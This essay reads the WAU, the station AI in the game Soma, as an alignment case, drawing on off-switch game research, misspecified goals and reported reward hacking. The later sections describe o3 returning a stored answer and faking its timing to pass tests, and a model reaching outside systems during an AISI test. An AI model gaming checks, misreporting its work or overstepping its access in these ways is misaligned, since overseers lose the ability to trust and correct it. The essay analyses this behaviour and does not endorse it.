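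The WAU's stillness at Alpha looks more like the third move, but there are simpler explanations. Sarachim thought it couldn't defend itself there, and Daemian Lucifer wondered whether it knew that Simon was carrying poison. If it didn't know, it wasn't deferring to anyone. The wiki's editors think the WAU sends the Leviathan to kill Ross because it is angry about his attempts to destroy it, which would be hard to reconcile with Felblood's view that it respects people's choices.

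PATHOS-II differs from the model in other ways. The model has one person, who knows what she wants, but on the station Ross wanted to end the WAU and Dahl wanted it left alone, so the WAU would have needed some way to decide whose objection counted. The robot in the model also decides whether to disable its off switch, whereas Ross and Wolchezk had removed the WAU's external controls before anyone had a reason to use them.

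*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) questions how much the result proves. It argues that the robot in the model is already trying to do what is best for a person, and that nobody knows how to build a machine that reliably does this. The objection applies to the WAU. If Carthage told it only to keep people alive, being unsure what they wanted wouldn't change what it did, because giving them what they wanted was never its goal.

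The robot also needs the right amount of doubt. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for many more kinds of belief and human error than the original model, and finds that whether the robot defers depends on how much it trusts its own judgement and how much it trusts the person's. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that an overconfident robot may stop deferring. It also describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that doesn't rely on doubt. Thornley would build a machine with no preference between running for a short time and a long time. A WAU built this way could still care for its patients while it was on, but it wouldn't fight to stay on for their sake.

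A machine that never resists shutdown could still fail by trying to get itself switched off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore calls for a machine that neither blocks nor forces a shutdown, and otherwise does its job properly.

The original result also depends on the person knowing everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, 2024) dropped this assumption and found that even a perfectly helpful robot may sometimes do better by not asking a perfectly rational person.

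In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the machine knows which system its code was written for. Each combination is equally likely. Code for the old system is worth +3 on the old system and -1 on the new one, where it does little harm. Code for the new system is worth +5 on the new system and -5 on the old one, which it crashes.

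If the machine always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average of +1. The average rises to +1.75 if the machine runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, but the person then loses the chance to stop half of what the machine does. Telling the person more does not always solve this, because Garber and colleagues found cases where the machine deferred less when the person was better informed or the machine was less informed.

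Simon and the WAU each know things that the other doesn't. The WAU's gel runs through the whole station, so it may know how many people it is keeping alive and whether they are in pain. Simon knows what it is like to wake up in a body the WAU has made. Garber and colleagues showed that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely decide alone. The WAU can't tell Simon anything, so he has to decide from what he has seen on the way to Alpha and what Ross tells him.

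## How closely the WAU matches real concerns about AI

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. Soma looks like a natural example because the WAU seems to mean well but does terrible things. However, critics writing about the game rarely discuss alignment, and alignment researchers seem to have written almost nothing about the game.

### Who reads Soma as a story about AI

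Critical Video Game Studies comes closest to reading the WAU in terms of AI alignment. Its essay describes machines as imperfect extensions of people that give us the results we asked for, "if not quite the ones we wanted". It compares the WAU to a broken-down spaceship in an episode of *Doctor Who*, which has orders to repair itself whatever the consequences and harvests its crew for parts. The essay blames the WAU's programmers, whose assumptions about survival kept them from writing an instruction that would work.

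This is a good short description of a misspecified objective. The comparison is less exact because the spaceship uses people as material for another job, while the WAU's job is to preserve people.

Ambigaming Corner also says the WAU follows "an incomplete program". It describes the WAU as an artificial general intelligence, a system that could learn any task a human can. If so, its failure is harder to excuse, since it could presumably have learned what Amy Azzaro wanted. But the essay argues that people can't define humanity either, and that Catherine also had good intentions when her ARK led to suicides she hadn't foreseen.

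The podcast Triple Click made a bolder claim in the title of its 13 August 2026 episode, *Soma's AI Horror Story Is Even More Relevant Today* (Maximum Fun, 2026). The episode notes call the game "a riveting story about brain scans" and criticize the voice acting, but they don't mention the WAU. The "AI" in the title could therefore mean the copied minds rather than the WAU. Thomas Grip's remark that AI was part of what the whole game was about is ambiguous in the same way.

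Other critics notice the WAU but focus on other subjects. Smith, in *Ideologies Kinda Feller*, writes that the gel keeps everything alive in any condition, as if machines could understand life only "in binary terms". But he finds Simon and Catherine more interesting than the questions they discuss. Andrade thinks the game is about what a mind loses when it leaves its body. Scholars have mostly written about identity, as Sawa did in her article on posthumanism and Jenelle Salisbury on the Blog of the APA.

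Mikael Hedberg, who wrote the game, told Andrade that the story began with Grip's pitch for a game that opened inside the head of a robot at the bottom of the sea. Hedberg described the WAU as trying everything to save humanity, with Simon as its first stable result. This supports the players who thought the WAU was working by trial and error, although the robot copy of Gavin Finley in the short stories seems to have been stable a year earlier.

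People who write about AI safety tend to choose other stories. AISafety.info's *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment* covers King Midas, the Sorcerer's Apprentice, HAL, Isaac Asimov's robots and Skynet (the military AI in the *Terminator* films), but not the WAU. *LifeKeeper Diaries*, a post on LessWrong, doesn't mention Soma either, although the interactive story it presents has almost the same premise. An AI must keep one human alive, and players choose among 16 AI personalities and skip ahead by 1, 10 or 100 years to read what each has done.

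One reader of that post complained that the AI always describes its restrictions as good and necessary, and that the human's diary would read very differently. Soma has the opposite problem, because players meet the people the WAU has saved but never learn its reasons.

Because the researchers have said nothing about Soma, the case for it as an unusually good story about alignment comes from a few critics and players, and nobody seems to have checked it in detail. The researchers' silence doesn't count against the game, since they may not have played it.

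### Three ways to save ten people

A small example with invented numbers shows how a machine could do very well at preserving people and still produce something like PATHOS-II.

Suppose ten people are stranded on an undersea station, and a machine can do one of three things:

- It can give them a good life for a year, after which the supplies run out and they die.
- It can wire them to life support indefinitely, awake but unable to move.
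- It can let them die now and run five copies of each person in robots, all of them distressed.

The table covers the first ten years. The score for each year of life runs from -10 to +10, where 0 means the year is no better or worse for the person than not existing.

| Option | Years of breathing, all bodies | Years of running, all minds | Score per year of life | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
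| Ten people live well for a year | 10 | 10 | +8 | +80 |
| Ten people on life support | 100 | 100 | -4 | -400 |
| Fifty distressed copies | 0 | 500 | -6 | -3,000 |

A machine that counts breathing bodies will choose life support, and one that counts running minds will make the copies. Only a machine that scores how well the lives go will choose the good year, and it will rank the options in exactly the opposite order from the machine that counts running minds.

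In the first year, a machine that counts breathing bodies would count ten whether the people were living well or on life support, so the count wouldn't favor either option. If a supply ship came every year, good care could continue without ever lowering the count below what life support would achieve. A programmer could then watch the machine for decades without learning that it was counting the wrong thing. After the comet ended the supplies, the two options gave very different totals.

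Scoring the lives doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the people on life support are asleep, having mildly pleasant dreams worth +1 a year each. Over ten years their total is +100, which beats the +80 for the good year, and the gap keeps growing. Fifty mildly contented copies would score +500 over the same ten years. A machine that added up these scores would put healthy people to sleep, as the WAU did at Theta.

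Most people would probably say the score left something out, such as whether anyone agreed to the dreams. They could add consent to the calculation, but then they would have to decide how many years of pleasant dreaming consent was worth. They could instead forbid the machine to put anyone to sleep without asking, which seems safer because no number of extra years could outweigh that rule.

### Where the resemblance holds

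The WAU's lack of malice matches what researchers worry about. AISafety.info reports that many people in the field dislike comparisons with *The Terminator* because the public sees Skynet as malicious rather than amoral. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* argues that the trouble comes because people are bad at defining what they want.

But the WAU, whose main goal is to keep people alive, is also unlike the machines that worry researchers most. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why future AI will be hard to align, predicts systems that are callously indifferent to whether people live or die. Amy might have been better off with an indifferent machine, since it would have had no reason to keep her alive.

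Grip's idea of a directive that works until the rest of the world dies is also a recognised concern. *Foom & Doom 2* distinguishes two ways in which a system can end up with the wrong goal:

- **Outer misalignment:** the programmers reward something they don't want. For example, they might give a system points when its code passes a set of tests, and the system replaces the tests with ones that always pass.
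- **Inner misalignment:** the system learns to value something that goes along with the reward during training but comes apart from it in a new situation.

If Carthage told the WAU only to keep people alive, the WAU is a case of outer misalignment. The instruction was always wrong, but nobody noticed while the station was running normally. If Carthage instead rewarded it for looking after the crew well, it could have learned to value a pulse because every healthy person has one, which would be inner misalignment. Outer misalignment is the better fit because Johan Ross's remarks about a protocol suggest an instruction, and the game never mentions training.

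The WAU's side effects match real concerns less consistently. The usual worry is that a machine will damage whatever its goal leaves out. The deformed sea life fits this well, because an instruction to preserve humanity gives the WAU no reason to protect fish. The deaths at Omicron fit less well. If they were an accident, the WAU killed people it was supposed to save, which looks more like incompetence than a badly chosen goal.

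Resistance to being switched off is the weakest match. The off-switch game suggests that a machine as sure of its goal as the WAU should defend itself, especially when its patients would probably die without it. Yet the WAU lets Simon walk up to its heart with the poison. It may have killed Raleigh Herber to stop her from delivering the same poison, but Soma leaves this open. Skynet is a flawed example in other ways, but it shows this problem more clearly because it fights back as soon as people try to disable it.

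### What the gel and the protocol leave out

The game skips a step that matters in real life, which is how an AI system would get the means to do so much harm. The WAU can put Simon's mind into Imogen Reed's corpse because structure gel does whatever the plot needs. A machine that controlled only the station's heating couldn't do that, though it could still do a lot of damage with a bad instruction. To do as much harm as the WAU, a real AI system would need people to give it tools and access, or it would have to take them.

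Soma is more realistic about the access the WAU had before the comet, which Carthage and its engineers simply gave it.

The gel also lets the WAU copy a human mind in full detail, but strangely, the WAU apparently can't tell that Amy would hate being stuck to a wall. A real system that could copy minds this well would have an enormous amount of information about what people want, though it might be unable to interpret that information or have no reason to use it.

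The WAU's protocol also makes it seem old-fashioned. Ross talks as if somebody had written down the machine's purpose. Developers build today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, by first training them to predict a huge amount of human writing. They then reward answers that people like and, increasingly, correct solutions to problems that a computer can check. The model's tendencies come from this training, and no file contains its true goal, so a modern Ross would have to infer that goal from the model's behavior.

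However, people still write part of the process by hand, namely the code that checks whether a solution is correct. *Foom & Doom 2* predicts that a future kind of AI will get its desires almost entirely from a reward written in code. If that is right, the WAU could resemble later systems more than current ones.

### Does the WAU misunderstand people, or not care?

Smith, Ambigaming Corner and Ross all attribute the WAU's mistakes to a lack of understanding. But the WAU might know that Amy is miserable and keep her breathing anyway, because her happiness was never part of its task.

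*Foom & Doom 2* explains how this could happen with the example of a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. Someone watching him learns that he wants ice cream, that queuing gets it for him and that nobody minds, but has no reason to join the queue unless they already want ice cream. Likewise, understanding Ahmed's feelings doesn't by itself make the watcher care about them. A hunter may understand very well what an animal is thinking and use this to kill it.

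Seeing someone sad tends to make most people want to help. The essay attributes this to social instincts that humans are born with. A machine wouldn't have them unless someone built them in, and the essay says nobody knows how to write that code yet.

Anyone trying to repair the WAU would need to know whether it misunderstood Amy or didn't care. Explaining what she needed might help if it had misunderstood her. But if it didn't care, it might use the explanation to build dreams that people like Simon couldn't see through. *Foom & Doom 2* mentions psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others and only made them better at faking empathy.

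The argument seems less convincing when applied to today's language models. A chatbot asked for help making paper clips gives ordinary advice and doesn't try to turn the planet into a factory. Many researchers have concluded that the old stories about literal-minded genies no longer apply. A language model running PATHOS-II would have learned from millions of pages of human writing that people don't want to live like Amy, and it would probably have consulted her about what she wanted.

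*Foom & Doom 2* accepts much of this, although it is very pessimistic overall. Ahmed's observer only learns facts about people, but a language model is also trained to produce writing like the writing it learns from, so a model trained on the writing of considerate people tends to write considerately.

The essay illustrates how much this matters with partly made-up numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. Before any training, a model has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing the proof. Learning from text raises this to 1 in 1,000. Rewarding answers that people like raises it to 1 in 100, and training on problems that a computer can check raises it to 30%. Learning from text therefore multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, while the later training multiplies it by only 300. On these numbers, the model gets nearly all its ability from imitating people, and it picks up human habits in the process.

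The essay gives two reasons not to be too reassured by this. First, the balance could change as developers train models more on problems with checkable solutions, because this training rewards success however the model achieves it. Rewarding pleasant answers doesn't fully protect against this, since a model that is waiting for a chance to behave badly gives the same answers in the meantime as one that will always behave well. Second, a future AI might not learn by imitating people at all, and would then have no human habits to keep.

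The second answer depends on a forecast about machines that nobody has built, so it can't tell us much about the systems people have now. The first is easier to test. The essay says that today's models generally aren't scheming against their users, and that developers will presumably fix some of the faulty training tasks that reward cheating. AISafety.info says there is active debate about whether understanding human intentions makes a model safer.

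Simon's dream at Theta, if the WAU made it, is evidence for both views. The mistake about Ashley looks like a misunderstanding, but the WAU had learned enough about Simon to make him comfortable. That fits a machine that learns about people only as far as its task requires, but also one that doesn't know people like to be asked.

### Real systems that met the letter of a task

Older AI systems that exploited badly written goals usually did so out of ignorance. One well-known program got a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners in a way its designers hadn't wanted. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that the program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it couldn't have known it was doing anything wrong.

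METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, found a different problem in OpenAI's model o3. In one test, it asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software had already calculated the correct answer to compare with o3's. o3 wrote code that found this stored answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. The code also interfered with the timing, so the program seemed almost infinitely fast.

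METR then asked o3 whether its plan followed the user's intention. It asked ten times, and o3 answered "no" every time.

Cheating like this was rare in most of METR's tests. On HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks in which o3 could read the whole scoring program. On one of those tasks, o3 cheated in every run. METR also tested different added instructions on another task, with 20 runs for each version. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR told o3 that the work would help scientists and have real consequences, it still planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs.

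*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a smaller test in which o3 cheated in all ten runs. Clearer instructions didn't help either, but an instruction that described the situation more fully reduced the number to three. Ten runs are too few to show how well this would work elsewhere, but the drop is large enough to suggest that o3's behaviour depended on what kind of situation it thought it was in.

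METR considers a similar explanation, that a model may treat a test as a game in which unusual solutions are allowed. On some tasks, o3 consistently said that its shortcuts were what the user wanted. This explanation makes o3 look less like a machine that knowingly ignores people, but it doesn't account for the ten "no" answers very well. METR also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knew of only one who had cheated as the models did.

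Newer models still cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of letters and numbers, under rules that limit what it may attack. All five models tried to get around the rules at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

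In one case, AISI had set up a test incorrectly, so it had no solution. The model kept going and ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but it could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. This is probably the closest real case to the WAU after the comet, because the model had a task it could no longer complete properly and tried increasingly drastic ways of completing it.

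AISI's results are less clear than METR's about whether the models knew they were doing wrong. When AISI asked them about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. It also found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, which suggests that the details of training matter more than capability alone.

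Researchers have begun to build tests for this problem. *SpecBench* (2026) has AI systems write large programs, giving them one set of tests and keeping another hidden. A system that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones has satisfied the measure without doing the job. On PATHOS-II, breathing would be a visible test, and a hidden one might check whether Amy would have agreed to her treatment.

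But somebody would have to think of the hidden test in advance, and even a visible test can be wrong. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a programming problem in which one of the tests is incorrect, so a model can pass them all only by writing code that gives a wrong answer. An honest programmer would fail that test and say why. The WAU would have had to do the same when it couldn't give Amy a life worth having.

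These cases support the general worry behind the WAU better than they support the game's specific version of it. The models were trying to get a high score, often by tampering with whatever produced it. As far as we know, nobody is scoring the WAU, and it isn't trying to fool anyone, since it does the same thing for Amy whether or not anyone is looking. The models also did far less harm than the WAU does. METR described the cheating it saw as relatively benign and easy to notice.

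METR warns that if developers punish a model whenever they catch it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways they can't see. It suggests correcting the faulty scoring program instead. For the WAU, that would mean changing what it counts as saving someone, but Ross may no longer have been able to do this by the time he wanted to.
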